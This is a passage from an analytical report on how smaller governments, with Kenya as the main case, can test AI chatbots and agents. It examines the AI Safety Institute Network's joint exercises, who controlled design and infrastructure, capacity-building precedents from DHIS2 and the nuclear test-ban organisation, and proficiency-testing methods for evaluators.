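If the ministry hasn't yet bought the chatbot, it might require it to diagnose at least 80% of pupils' mistakes and start with a 30-question test. If the chatbot gets 8 right, the 95% Wilson interval is about 14% to 44%, and the ministry can stop testing. If it gets 25 right, the interval is about 66% to 93%, which includes 80%, so the ministry has a reason to pay for a larger test.

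As with Kenya's ten fraud tasks, finding no harmful replies in a small test proves little. If 2% of the chatbot's replies are harmful, a test of 30 independent questions has about a 55% chance of revealing none. For serious harms, the ministry should write questions designed to provoke them, because a random sample of ordinary questions would have to be very large to reveal them.

INESIA's advice about stating limitations is therefore especially important for a cheap test. The ministry could report that the chatbot diagnosed 25 of 30 written mistakes, that nobody tested it in Swahili or in long conversations, and that rare harmful replies remain possible. A minister who reads this might approve a trial in a few supervised classrooms and pay for the missing tests before offering the chatbot to every school.

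## Who designed, ran and scored the shared tests

Governments with small budgets can also divide testing work among themselves. The Network's members have published three joint testing exercises: the pilot of November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025, and the agent exercise of July 2025. If working together passes on testing skill, the effect should be visible in these exercises, because smaller members worked directly with the institutes that make Inspect and Moonshot.

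Adan and colleagues used the three reports to record what each institute did. Two of the twelve African projects they studied are Kenya's contributions to these exercises. These records are the best public evidence for their argument that taking part doesn't by itself bring authority. However, part of that conclusion follows from how they define their terms, and the rest has more than one possible explanation.

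### Four questions about control

The researchers call their framework PAAI, short for power, access, adequacy and independence. To illustrate these terms, suppose an education ministry contributes fifty questions about fractions to a regional test of tutoring chatbots.

The ministry has some authority over the test's design because it wrote questions. But if another government decides whether a hint counts as an answer, picks the judge and analyses the results, the ministry has only "content authority", and the other government has "framework authority". Power over the test also includes infrastructure authority, or control over the compute, data, funding and model access that the test needs.

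Access covers terms such as how long the ministry can use the models and whether it runs them itself or only reads the output. Adequacy covers technical rigour and whether the test suits the place it is meant to describe. Independence includes the freedom to choose which models to test and to publish, repeat and continue the work. Adan and colleagues recorded authorship separately because a government can get credit for a test it couldn't run again.

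To find African projects, the researchers searched academic databases, policy reports and public code from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 in detail and kept twelve projects. Three researchers coded every case independently, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They didn't publish a measure of their initial agreement, such as kappa, so it's hard to tell how clear-cut the categories are.

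The comparison of the joint exercises uses one record per institute per exercise, 29 in total because the US sat out the third exercise. The pilot's report names only the three institutes that led it, so seven records have no information about what the institute did, and the comparison relies on the other 22.

### Who did what

This table counts the exercises in which each institute had each role:

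| Institute | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UK | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Singapore and the UK led all three exercises and ran models in each. In February 2025, Singapore ran the multilingual tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, wrote the guide for human annotators and led the analysis. According to Vij and colleagues, Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin Chinese tests to see whether a different computing environment changed the results. In July 2025, Singapore ran the tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, again on Moonshot.

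The UK organised the cybersecurity part of the July exercise differently. According to Seah and colleagues, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two sets of hacking puzzles with the same baseline settings, then varied different settings, such as the temperature or the token limit. The UK suggested code that translated messages and tool calls into Inspect's standard form, which probably made it easier for three institutes to run the same tests.

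The institutes' roles changed between exercises. Four of ten ran models in the second exercise, and six of nine did in the third. France, South Korea and the EU started running them, while Japan, which had co-led the second exercise, went back to translating, annotating and checking other people's labels.

Kenya's role grew, but only in design. In the second exercise, its staff annotated the Swahili replies and wrote the Swahili analysis. In the third, they also wrote the ten fraud tasks and helped analyse the hacking transcripts. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks.

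Adan and colleagues count Kenya and France as the only institutes that contributed new tasks without leading. This arguably understates Kenya's contribution, because its staff wrote their tasks for the exercise, while Seah and colleagues list France's contribution as 13 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing public benchmark.

Canada's role was similar to Kenya's. Its staff translated, annotated and analysed tests in Cantonese and Farsi, and worked on the cybersecurity analysis, but the reports don't mention Canada running any models.

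### Who decided what counted as a pass

Singapore wrote the annotation guides, so it had most of the authority over the framework. But the pass rates in both exercises came from human labels, not from the LLM judges, so Kenyan staff decided whether each Swahili reply passed, though they had to apply the guides' definition of a pass.

The other institutes also had some influence on the definitions. They discussed the harm categories and borderline cases throughout, and Australia and France proposed extra metrics for the third exercise. The records don't show how often Singapore accepted a suggestion, or whether it rejected any from Kenya.

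Adan and colleagues also point to the automated judges' poor results in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya had no control over the judges, so the people best placed to notice the errors had the least say over the tools. The researchers do not claim that this lack of control caused the poor results, and the judge in the second exercise did worst in Japanese even though Japan was a co-lead.

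A government can also shape a test without taking part in it. The third exercise used CAISI's agents and its version of the Cybench puzzles, so some of the design was American, although the study has no US record for that exercise. A ministry that downloads a ready-made test similarly adopts its author's decisions, though it can read the code and change them.

### The licence wasn't the obstacle

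Moonshot is open source, so Kenya could have installed it and run its own tasks without asking Singapore. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses the UK institute among other bodies, similarly says that publishing Inspect shares the capacity to evaluate even where governments don't share authority.

Cost is also unlikely to prevent a single run. If Kenya tested both agents on its ten tasks in English and Swahili, it would run 40 trials. At the illustrative price of $1 per trial, that would cost $40, plus a little for the judges. Testing both agents on all 156 tasks in nine languages would cost about $2,800.

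The hacking puzzles could cost much more. Each institute that ran Cybench gave the agent ten attempts at each of 40 puzzles, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Testing one model with one combination of settings could therefore take up to one billion tokens, which would cost $5,000 at $5 per million. Kenya's institute might reasonably have left the puzzles to others.

The pilot's mismatched scores were also a good methodological reason for Singapore to run all the fraud tasks. If eight institutes had each run the tasks in their own language, nobody could have told whether a gap between Swahili and French scores came from the agent or the set-up.

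Kenya could rerun the Swahili part of the second exercise today, because the datasets are public in Moonshot's code repository and both models have open weights. The third exercise is harder to repeat. The report calls the agents "Model A" and "Model B", and Model A has closed weights, so its developer could change or withdraw it. Adan and colleagues also found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the exercise or reuse its datasets. Kenya can presumably reuse the ten tasks it wrote, but it may not have a right to the annotation guide or the other 146 tasks.

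### Four ways to divide control

Adan and colleagues sort their cases by who held design authority and who held infrastructure authority, which gives four configurations.

They call the first "extractive collaboration", in which outsiders control the infrastructure and most or all of the design. Researchers in Barcelona, for example, used Spanish data to train a model to read fetal ultrasound scans, and wanted to know if it would work in African hospitals. Hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied scans from 120 patients. Ten people at African institutions became co-authors for collecting images, but the design, training and analysis took place in Spain. The project ran on one ordinary graphics card, so better hardware alone wouldn't have given the African hospitals a larger role.

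The study puts both of Kenya's roles in this category, which seems harsh for the second. The Kenyan staff chose a local risk, wrote tasks about it and co-authored the report. They had much more say than the hospitals, though neither group controlled the machines.

In "dependent innovation", a team designs an evaluation but relies on others to run or sustain it. One example is AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages. Masakhane, a community of African researchers, built it from 22 datasets and ran it on credits from Google and OpenAI.

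"Constrained independence" means a team designs the evaluation and has at least partial control of the infrastructure, but lacks the resources to do much more. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, is in this position. It designed and ran its own speech recognition tests with grant money, and needs another grant to continue.

In the July 2025 exercise, the EU AI Office ran hacking tests that others had designed, which makes it the example of "execution without design". A ministry is in much the same position if it installs Moonshot, selects a cookbook (a ready-made set of tests) and reads the grade.

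None of the twelve African projects fits this last configuration. Most of the teams could design an evaluation but lacked secure control of the resources to run it. A free framework saves such a team some programming, but it mainly helps people who want to run tests and can't yet write them. Kenya's institute, for instance, already had tasks, so it would have gained more from a model account in its own name than from another set of benchmarks.

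### Comparing the African projects

The study rates only two projects, Sunbird and SAfriSenti, as highly independent. Sunbird wanted to know how much recorded speech a system needs to learn Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. It prepared 270 hours of training audio, trained its own models and tested them on 6,910 samples. The work took about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors. Even at $20 an hour, that would cost $400.

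SAfriSenti, a project at two South African universities, collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages of Southern Africa. Native-speaking volunteers helped label the tweets, and the team adapted existing multilingual models to recognise their sentiment. The project had no specific funding, and the team used university computers and paid for some cloud time. The team didn't need anyone's permission to publish, but it could label only as many tweets as its volunteers had time for.

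AfroBench and Uhura are rated "partial". For Uhura, another Masakhane project, people translated two English tests, one on science and one on truthfulness, into six African languages. The team then tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' online services. OpenAI provided free credits, and several co-authors worked there. The team published its results independently, but either company could have cut off its access. AfroBench has the same weakness, although its team also made a smaller version, AfroBench-Lite, that others can run more cheaply.

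Better computers alone may not have made AfroBench and Uhura as independent as Sunbird, because the difference depends at least partly on which models the teams chose to test. Sunbird and SAfriSenti tested models that they had trained or adapted themselves, so no company could take those models away. Uhura tested commercial models, and even with a large grant and many graphics processors, its team would still have needed OpenAI's permission to test GPT-4o.

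By the same standard, a ministry that wants to test a commercial chatbot will probably never be fully independent. Rich countries have this problem too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that when a leading company refuses to show the UK institute an unreleased model, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Adan and colleagues plan to apply their framework to evaluators in high-income countries, which would show how many reach "high".

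### What the definitions guarantee

The study's main pattern is that independence follows infrastructure authority. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. But they say the cases also show that design authority alone never raised independence above "partial".

But their coding rules also guarantee this. They define "partial" as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone can withdraw. A team that controls the design but not the infrastructure fits that definition almost exactly, so no such team could have received a higher rating.

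Even without this problem, the sample would be too small to show much. Africans led the design of six of the projects that ran tests. Two of these six also had full control of their infrastructure, and the same two got the high ratings. If the two high ratings had been assigned to the six projects at random, they would have gone to those two projects one time in 15.

The researchers also seem to draw the boundary between configurations unevenly. Their rule is that a company's credits give a project partial control. They apply it to Lelapa AI, a South African company that trained and tested a small language model on free Microsoft credits. But they code infrastructure authority as external for AfroBench, Uhura and IrokoBench, another Masakhane benchmark, although all three used companies' credits. There may be good reasons for this. For example, Lelapa had venture funding to fall back on,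 and outside partners ran some of AfroBench's infrastructure. Applying the rule strictly would move these three projects from dependent innovation to constrained independence, but leave their independence at "partial".

These objections don't change the fact that all twelve projects ran on time-limited resources, or that none documents standing infrastructure that would let a team test next year's models. Whatever labels are used, most of these teams would have to ask for help before they could repeat their work.

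### Was the division of labour chosen?

The exercise records don't show why Kenya ran no models. It may have wanted to but lacked the means, or the members may have agreed that its time was better spent writing tasks. It may also have run some tests that the report doesn't mention. Adan and colleagues acknowledge all these possibilities.

Canada has no recorded runs, but it wasn't short of resources. In 2024, its government promised C$50 million for an AI safety institute. The report on the third exercise has nine Canadian authors, by the researchers' estimate, compared with seven from South Korea, six from France and four from the EU, whose institutes all ran models. Canada therefore probably chose its role, and a lack of recorded runs is weak evidence that an institute can't run models.

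In the same figures, Kenya had four authors, as many as the EU, which makes it less likely that Kenya was simply too small. Seah and colleagues say that the Network's members split up the cybersecurity analysis to use their resources efficiently.

Still, the same role in a division of labour is much less risky for a member that could do the other jobs if it had to. If Canada disagrees with a result, or wants to test a new model in Farsi, it can probably pay for the run and find staff to do it, while Kenya may have to wait for another exercise. The researchers plan to interview participants and may learn whether Kenya asked to run its own tasks.

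### The case for specialisation

Before the Network's first meeting, several analysts argued that its members shouldn't all do the same work. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommended using each member's comparative advantage. The US, UK and Singapore could take on more responsibility, while members such as Kenya and Australia contributed in more specialised ways. Giving every new institute its own project might waste time and put institutes under pressure before they were ready.

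*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests dividing the research by subject. One institute might study how models work internally while another tests whether they help people acquire dangerous biological skills. Few governments could hire enough experts in both fields.

Adan herself has made part of this case. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) warned that an institute in every country might be wasteful duplication and mentioned regional institutes as an alternative. They proposed tiers of membership, in which countries with established institutes could vote and lead working groups, while countries with newer efforts could join the groups without a vote. They also suggested joint funding for members that lack resources. The tiers are hard to reconcile with her 2026 view that every participant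 in an exercise should lead part of it, though a country without a vote in the Network could still lead a set of tasks.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a regional institute to serve as a continental hub for research, testing and training. A hub could afford engineers and compute that few African governments could justify alone. But it could recreate the same division on a smaller scale. If the hub were in Nairobi, it might write excellent tests in Swahili and ask Senegal only to translate them into Wolof. Some countries are building their own bodies instead. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that the aims of Eswatini's new centre include making African businesses less dependent on outside assessments.

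Specialisation saves money, and a small institute probably learns more about its own risks by writing ten good fraud tasks than by spending the same months on servers. But specialisation has two weaknesses as a long-term plan.

Early advantages can reinforce themselves. CSIS recommends that members' say in the Network be proportional to the money, time and expertise they contribute. Members with large budgets would then choose which risks to test for and which methods to use, and the resulting tests would suit their needs best. A poorer country's finance ministry would have little reason to fund more of this testing, so the country's institute and its say in the Network would both stay small.

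The other is that a specialised member depends on its partners to continue joint testing. The US took no part in the third exercise, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes a broader American withdrawal from joint testing. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute's account of the Network's July 2026 meeting doesn't mention a new one. Kenya therefore can't count on another exercise to show how the models of late 2026 handle its fraud tasks.

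Australia shows that a specialised role needn't be permanent. CSIS had grouped it with Kenya in 2024, when neither government had said clearly whether it would set up an institute. Australia then ran models in both 2025 exercises, relying on outside experts. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists researchers who helped with the February exercise from five organisations, including the national science agency's data unit, a university institute and a security company.

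Kenya has fewer such organisations, but some people there have relevant skills. In Qhala's critique of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, Kenyan researchers found that the test relied too much on expert opinion and covered tropical diseases too little. They proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines but didn't run it.

Much of the disagreement goes away if members specialise for most tests but can each repeat the ones that matter most to them. Kenya needs to be able to change the scoring rule for a fraud task, run the task on a new model and publish the result, but it doesn't need to run hacking puzzles in nine languages. A government that can test for its own risks in this way could leave the rest to others without giving up much independence.

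### Conditions for the next exercise

Adan and colleagues turn their framework into conditions for future joint tests, and apply them to Kenya's role in July 2025:

| Condition | Kenya, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Every participant leads a harm category or family of tasks, including its metrics and scoring | Partly met: wrote tasks but didn't set the scoring |
| Every participant gets models and compute directly | Not met on the public record |
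| Written terms set out access and renewal over several years | No public evidence |
| Tasks reflect local risks, and someone checks the judges in each language | Partly met: local tasks, but unreliable judges in Swahili |
| Participants can publish separately and keep using the data and tools | Partly met: co-authorship, but no documented right to reuse |

Organisers can check all of these against documents, and some would cost almost nothing. For example, the agreement that members make before they start could include a paragraph on the right to reuse the data. Singapore has already published the datasets from the second exercise, so it has no general objection to sharing data.

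Direct access to models is affordable for small tests. An organiser could keep one central run so that results are comparable, and give each participant an account with a $100 limit to rerun its own tasks. Kenya could then compare its results with Singapore's and look for the cause of any difference, as the pilot teams did. Access over several years is harder to promise, because organisers depend on AI companies and annual budgets.

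The condition about leading a family of tasks would work better if leadership were divided by risk rather than by language. Kenya could write the scoring rule for fraud, and all nine institutes could apply it in their own languages. If each institute scored its own language by its own rules, nobody could compare results across languages.

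## How testing skill is passed on and how it can be checked

Other governments could let Kenya write the scoring rule for fraud in the next joint exercise, but Kenyan staff would also need the skill to write a good one. They could read Inspect's source code, copy another institute's rule, take a course, or spend a few months beside people who do this work every day. They would learn more from some of these methods than from others, and other fields have decades of experience with most of them.

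### What the code leaves out

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know how to do but can't fully put into words, such as riding a bicycle. Some of the skill of testing AI is tacit. Beginners can learn from a guide to read the transcripts of wrong answers, but it's harder to write down what makes one transcript out of fifty look odd, or when a believable score deserves a day of checking.

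In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and some that had such contact still failed.

Some knowledge seems tacit only because nobody has written it down. Written instructions helped Amazon's coding assistants design much better evaluations, so at least part of design skill can be written down. A ministry can also show a coding agent a strange log and ask what might have gone wrong. This probably helps a lot with common faults. It helps less with rare or local ones, and an official still has to decide whether to believe the agent.

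How much people learn from a document or an expert also depends on what they already know. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argue that this depends largely on the related knowledge the firm already has. In one experiment they cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. In another, nearly all the students wrote new programs by imitating examples, and their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked. Similarly, a ministry programmer who copies a file from Inspect Evals to write a new test depends on understanding why the original works.

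The argument implies that brief exposure isn't enough to train people, and that little carries over to the next kind of problem if they stop practising one before they have mastered it. It also implies that a single expert isn't enough, because colleagues need some background to understand what the expert tells them, and that consultants can fill only part of the gap, because they don't know the organisation's own needs and routines.

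Cohen and Levinthal also doubt that repetition leads to new skills. People who repeat a task get better at it, but they don't get the varied experience that helps them create something new. Ministry staff who run the same Moonshot cookbook fifty times will mostly get faster at running it, and may not learn to write their own tests. They would probably learn more by changing one thing at a time, such as the judge or the length limit, predicting how the score will change, and then checking.

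The most worrying part of the theory is "lockout". A firm that neglects a fast-moving field at the start may never catch up, because it can't tell which developments matter and each later step costs more. Cohen and Levinthal were writing about firms, and I think lockout is less likely for governments that want to test AI. Coding agents keep making it cheaper to start, and much early knowledge goes out of date, so a team that starts in 2027 can skip the benchmarks of 2023. But a government with nobody who understands testing may not notice that it needs such people. If a vendor advertises a 94% success rate, for example, officials may not think to ask how many attempts the chatbot had.

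### Copying the look of an institution

A government can set up a testing institute with a website, a director and a copy of Inspect and still be unable to test much. Development researchers call this "isomorphic mimicry", in which an organisation gains legitimacy by copying the outward form of successful organisations without doing what they do.

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) gives the example of Mozambique's system for managing public money. On a standard assessment used by aid donors, the system ranked above those of all other African countries except South Africa and Mauritius. But it averaged a B on the parts covering laws and formal procedures and a C on those covering what officials did in practice. Ministry officials said the new system required management skills they didn't have, and that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

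Foreign aid paid for a modern courthouse in the Solomon Islands. It was used only twice in its first year, while the country had a backlog of 800 cases.

The researchers chose these examples because they knew them well, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. The gap between B and C may also be innocent. Passing a law is easier than changing daily practice, so a country that is improving normally might get the better grade for its laws first.

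Pritchett and colleagues accept that copying works well for problems with a universal technical solution, such as a vaccine. Much of an evaluation framework is like this, because code that logs a model's replies works equally well in London and Maputo. Judging whether a Swahili reply to a pupil is acceptable takes much more local knowledge. A smaller government can therefore safely copy the software but should be more careful with the harm categories, passing marks and report templates that come with it.

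The researchers also describe "premature load bearing", in which a new organisation has to do too much too soon. For example, an institute with four staff might have to certify every AI product its government buys. It would probably only have time to run a standard cookbook on each product and file the grade. It would do better to test one product properly.

An institute that exists mostly in name can still be useful, because it gives other institutes somebody to invite to a joint exercise. Its effect on decisions is the easiest way to see whether it has become more than a name. If it has existed for two years and none of its results has delayed a purchase, changed a contract or led to a further test, it may not be doing much.

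### Health software that ministries made their own

DHIS2 is free, open-source software that health ministries use to collect and analyse figures from clinics. It grew out of work in South Africa in the 1990s, and a centre at the University of Oslo now leads its development. More than 70 countries use it, most of them developing.

Ministries received training and support as well as the software. Oslo and its partners run courses, and regional support groups in Africa and Asia help ministries set up the system, repair it and train staff, often over many years. These groups can pass on tacit knowledge because their engineers work alongside ministry staff on the ministry's own problems.

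Many ministries now do much of this work themselves. Their staff design data-entry forms, manage national servers and train district health workers. Some adopters have gone further. In early 2020, a team in Sri Lanka adapted DHIS2 to track travellers who might be carrying Covid-19, and other countries then reused the design. But Sri Lanka already had a local support group and had spent years training doctors in health informatics, so the case also illustrates absorptive capacity.

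Most ministries still depend on Oslo for the core software, and on Norway and international health funds for much of the money behind it. Good software also doesn't ensure that anyone uses the figures. For example, a district office can file complete reports every month and never use them to change a vaccine delivery.

DHIS2 is the more hopeful of the two precedents because it shows that users of free software can become designers. But it may make the prospects for AI testing look better than they are. Health staff get regular practice because clinics report every month, whereas a ministry may buy one chatbot every few years. A form for counting malaria cases also stays useful much longer than most AI tests.

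### What the test-ban organisation gives national data centres

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is preparing to verify a treaty, not yet in force, that bans all nuclear explosions. Sensors around the world detect vibrations, sound waves and radioactive particles or gases. The organisation's data centre in Vienna analyses this data, then sends both data and analysis to governments that have signed the treaty.

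The Vienna centre leaves it to states to decide whether an event was a nuclear test (Chaari 2025, *Enhancing the Role of National Data Centres in CTBT Verification*). A government that can't read the data has to trust another country's reading, much as a ministry that borrows an AI test has to trust the test's author. The CTBTO therefore helps governments set up national data centres with their own analysts.

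The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) supplies national data centres with software, equipment and training. *Software for NDCs, Status and Future* (Villagran-Herrera, Keda and Graham, 2025) says that national centres can use the software package, NDC-in-a-Box, to replicate the Vienna centre's results or to process the data by their own criteria. This is a good model for AI testing because a beginner can first reproduce a known result, then change the method and see how the result changes.

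CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that 17 states have set up or revived a national centre and 19 have received equipment under a programme that began in 2022. In 2025, about 560 people took part in 24 training events. Some training happens during installation. When Yemen received its equipment in April 2025, CTBTO guided the national centre's staff as they installed the server themselves.

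Some national centres now help to improve the tools. Twenty-five of them tested new analysis software and sent feedback in a trial that ended in July 2025. The French, Norwegian and American centres have contributed software, but all three countries are wealthy and have long experience in the field. The records contain much less information about what newer centres can do without help.

The best evidence of continuing dependence is in CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Since 1999, the organisation has trained more than 12,700 technical staff and station operators from all 187 states that have signed the nuclear test ban treaty. Yet in August 2025, 34 of those states had no access to its monitoring data, and some of the others made limited use of it. The number of people trained is therefore a poor measure of what a government can do. Lack of access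 doesn't prove lack of skill, however, since a government may not have registered any users.

People also lose what they learn because of practical problems. *NDC Training 2.0* (Agrebi, Al-Dulaimi and colleagues, 2017) lists difficulties that new centres reported, including too few staff, unreliable power and poor internet. Donated equipment failed because of dead backup batteries, broken hard disks and faulty cooling fans. The organisation responded with spare parts and follow-up visits by experts. Some centres also complained that they had no part in choosing new tools.

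Chaari, Agrebi and colleagues (2025) separate individual competence from organisational capability, which includes infrastructure, procedures and collaboration. The same distinction applies to AI testing. If a ministry's only programmer takes an excellent course and then leaves for a bank, the ministry still lacks the capability to test AI, even though the programmer learned how.

The CTBTO also has more support than most AI testing bodies could expect. Its approved budget for 2025 was about $139 million, though much of this pays for monitoring. Yet that year it was still developing ways to measure the effect of its training, more than 25 years after the training began. Anyone starting a training programme for AI testing should decide how to measure its effect before the first course.

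### How governments now learn AI testing

Governments have several ways to learn AI testing, but some of them exist mainly as agreements or documents:

| Route | What the public record shows | What it could teach |
|---|---|---|
| Joint debugging | Delivered in the 2024 pilot | Finding faults in a test run |
| Contributing code | Delivered, but Inspect Evals now limits who can contribute | Turning a published test into working code |
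| Joint red-teaming | Delivered with nine Asian countries in late 2024 | Describing and testing for local harms |
| Secondments | The UK and US agreed in 2024 to explore them | Everyday judgement |
| UK–Australia partnership | An agreement between governments | Depends on what staff do together |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | An agreement among South-East Asian governments | Shared regional tests, if members build them |
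| Singapore and Rwanda's AI playbook for small states | Published in 2024 | Policy options |

Joint debugging may teach the most for the effort involved. In the pilot, the three institutes worked on a real fault whose cause nobody knew at first, so staff could watch experienced colleagues make guesses, check them and drop the wrong ones, which documents usually leave out. A smaller government could join such sessions by video without running any models.

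Secondments, in which staff work at another institute for some months, probably pass on the most tacit knowledge. But a small team has to manage without the person, who may get a better job offer while away. It may work better for an expert to visit the smaller institute for two weeks and train the whole team on its own tests and machines, as the CTBTO's experts do on their follow-up visits.

Courses are easier to offer to many governments at once. The research on absorptive capacity suggests that participants should bring a test from their own work and keep improving it with a mentor after the course. The volunteer groups that built tests for Inspect Evals worked in a similar way.

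Bilateral partnerships and regional networks can pay for any of these activities, but signing an agreement doesn't train anyone. In November 2026, Australia's prime minister announced a digital cooperation package at the ASEAN summit. According to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026), Australia will try to promote its AI safety standards in South-East Asia. If it sends only the standards, governments may copy only their form. It could also send people who have tested models, since Australia ran tests in both of the 2025 joint exercises.

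The ASEAN network could be especially useful because its members share some languages and problems. Malaysia and Indonesia, for instance, could pool tests of scams in closely related languages. Officials can use the playbook to learn how other small states approach AI policy, but they still need someone to point out when they misread a transcript.

Governments often describe planned and completed training in the same terms, so the two are easy to confuse. For example, *Training Course on NDC Capacity Building*, from the test-ban organisation CTBTO, announces a course in Vienna for March 2026, while NACOSTI's *Regional Basic Training Course on NDC Capacity Building for the African Region* reports on a two-week course that Kenya hosted in August 2024. Only the second is evidence that people received training, and neither shows what they could do afterwards, which would have to be tested.

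### Proficiency testing

Laboratories have a standard way to check each other's work. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends every laboratory the same material, such as a water sample with a known amount of lead. Each one measures it and reports a result. The organiser then calculates a score:

$$z = \frac{\text{result} - \text{reference value}}{\text{allowed spread}}.$$

Organisers usually count a score between −2 and 2 as a pass, a score beyond ±3 as a failure, and anything in between as a warning. The CTBTO uses this method every year to test its radionuclide laboratories, which look for traces of nuclear explosions.

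For AI, the "sample" could be a fixed version of an open model and a fixed set of questions. Take the three mathematics scores from the 2024 pilot. Suppose the organiser uses the American score of 96.4 as the reference value and allows a spread of 1.5 points:

| Result | Calculation | z | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, first run | (89.9 − 96.4) / 1.5 | −4.3 | Fail |
| UK | (94.8 − 96.4) / 1.5 | −1.1 | Pass |
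| Singapore, after debugging | (96.2 − 96.4) / 1.5 | −0.1 | Pass |

A ministry that got −4.3 would know that something was wrong, even if 89.9% had looked reasonable. It would then have a good reason to read the transcripts to find out what.

Whether a participant passes depends on the allowed spread. The UK would score −3.2 and fail with a spread of 0.5 points, while Singapore's first run would score −1.9 and pass with a spread of 3.5. The organiser should choose the spread according to how governments will use the results. A spread of 1.5 lets a participant be wrong by up to three points in either direction, so two participants could differ by six points and both pass. That may be precise enough to rule out a bad chatbot, but it's too loose for choosing between two good ones.

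Competent participants can also fall outside ±2 by chance. If the results of ten competent participants vary by the allowed spread, there's about a 37% chance that at least one will fall outside that range. A single warning should therefore lead to another look, and only repeated warnings should damage an institute's reputation.

The reference value is harder to choose for AI than for water. An organiser can add a known amount of lead to a water sample, but nobody knows a model's "true" score, which depends partly on the settings. The American score is only one institute's result. Organisers in other fields often use the median of all participants' results, but this fails if most participants make the same mistake. If eight of ten governments install the same framework and keep the same bad default setting, the two that fix it will appear to be wrong.

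One way around this is to split the test in two. First, every participant scores the same 200 saved replies, and their scores are compared with marks that experts have already agreed on. This costs almost nothing because nobody has to run a model. Then the participants run the model themselves. If a ministry passes the first part and fails the second, the fault is probably in its prompts, its length limit or the way it connects to the model.

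The organiser should also set the question and the purpose but let participants choose the length limit and the rule for extracting answers, since these settings caused Singapore's low score. If it instead sends out a finished configuration file, anyone who can type a command will get a score near zero.

Even a well-designed proficiency test mainly checks whether a government can run a test and choose sensible settings. A ministry could match the reference result exactly ($z = 0$) every year and still assume that a chatbot that scores well on school mathematics is a good tutor.

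### Checking whether people can interpret a result

The test-ban community has a much better way to check interpretation. Since 2007, Germany's geological institute has organised exercises in which national data centres investigate a partly invented event. *The challenging multi-technology scenario of the NPE 2024*, by Ross, Steinberg and colleagues, describes one in which a fictional state, Andlantis, asked other countries to help it interpret measurements suggesting that its neighbour, Bezores, had tested a nuclear weapon.

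Andlantis supplied convincing but fake evidence that an ordinary earthquake in the Azores was a nuclear test. Its seismic data had the signature of an explosion, its sound recordings resembled those from North Korea's 2013 test, and its readings showed radioactive xenon in a similar ratio to the one measured after that test. Genuine data from the international network showed normal earthquake characteristics and normal levels of xenon, and data from an underwater sensor showed that Andlantis's time stamps were two hours off.

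Participants therefore had to question where the data came from and compare it with other evidence, as well as run the software correctly. They also couldn't assume that an accusation would be false, because in the 2019 exercise the fictional state had carried out a nuclear test and tried to distract attention from it. Ross and colleagues don't report how many centres reached the right answer in 2024, so their account is better evidence of a good method than of the centres' skill. CTBTO's *2026 NDC Workshop*, in Montevideo from 7 to 11 December, is due to discuss the first results of this year's exercise.

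The Network or a regional body could do the same with AI evaluation logs. It could send each participant twelve logs, eight of which contain a planted fault. In one, a length limit cuts off the replies. In others, the model grades its own answers, refusals count as inability, or a wrong file name makes a task impossible. The other four logs are sound, and at least one of them has a low score because the model really is bad at the task. Participants would say whether each score is trustworthy and what conclusions it supports.

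The test includes sound logs because a team could otherwise get full marks by rejecting every log. A simple score is the share of faulty logs that a team catches minus the share of sound logs that it wrongly rejects. A team that rejects all twelve logs gets $1 - 1 = 0$. A team that catches six of the eight faulty logs and rejects one of the four sound ones gets $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. Twelve logs are too few to rank countries, but a team can use them to see which kinds of fault it misses.

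Some assessment questions should cover how to use test results in a decision. Participants could receive two chatbots' scores on a test with too few questions to show which is better, then advise a minister which to buy. A team that recommends the higher scorer based on the scores alone has misread the result, even if it is good at running tests.

Participants will probably want to use AI assistants, and the organiser should allow this because they would use them at work. But a member of staff should then have to explain the conclusion in a short interview and say what would change it. This takes little effort and would quickly reveal an official who had pasted in an answer without understanding it.

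### Checking whether people can design a test

Test design is harder to check because a new test has no known correct result to compare against. Reviewers can read the items and judge whether they fit the risk, but experts may disagree, and a test that looks sensible can still miss what it's meant to find.

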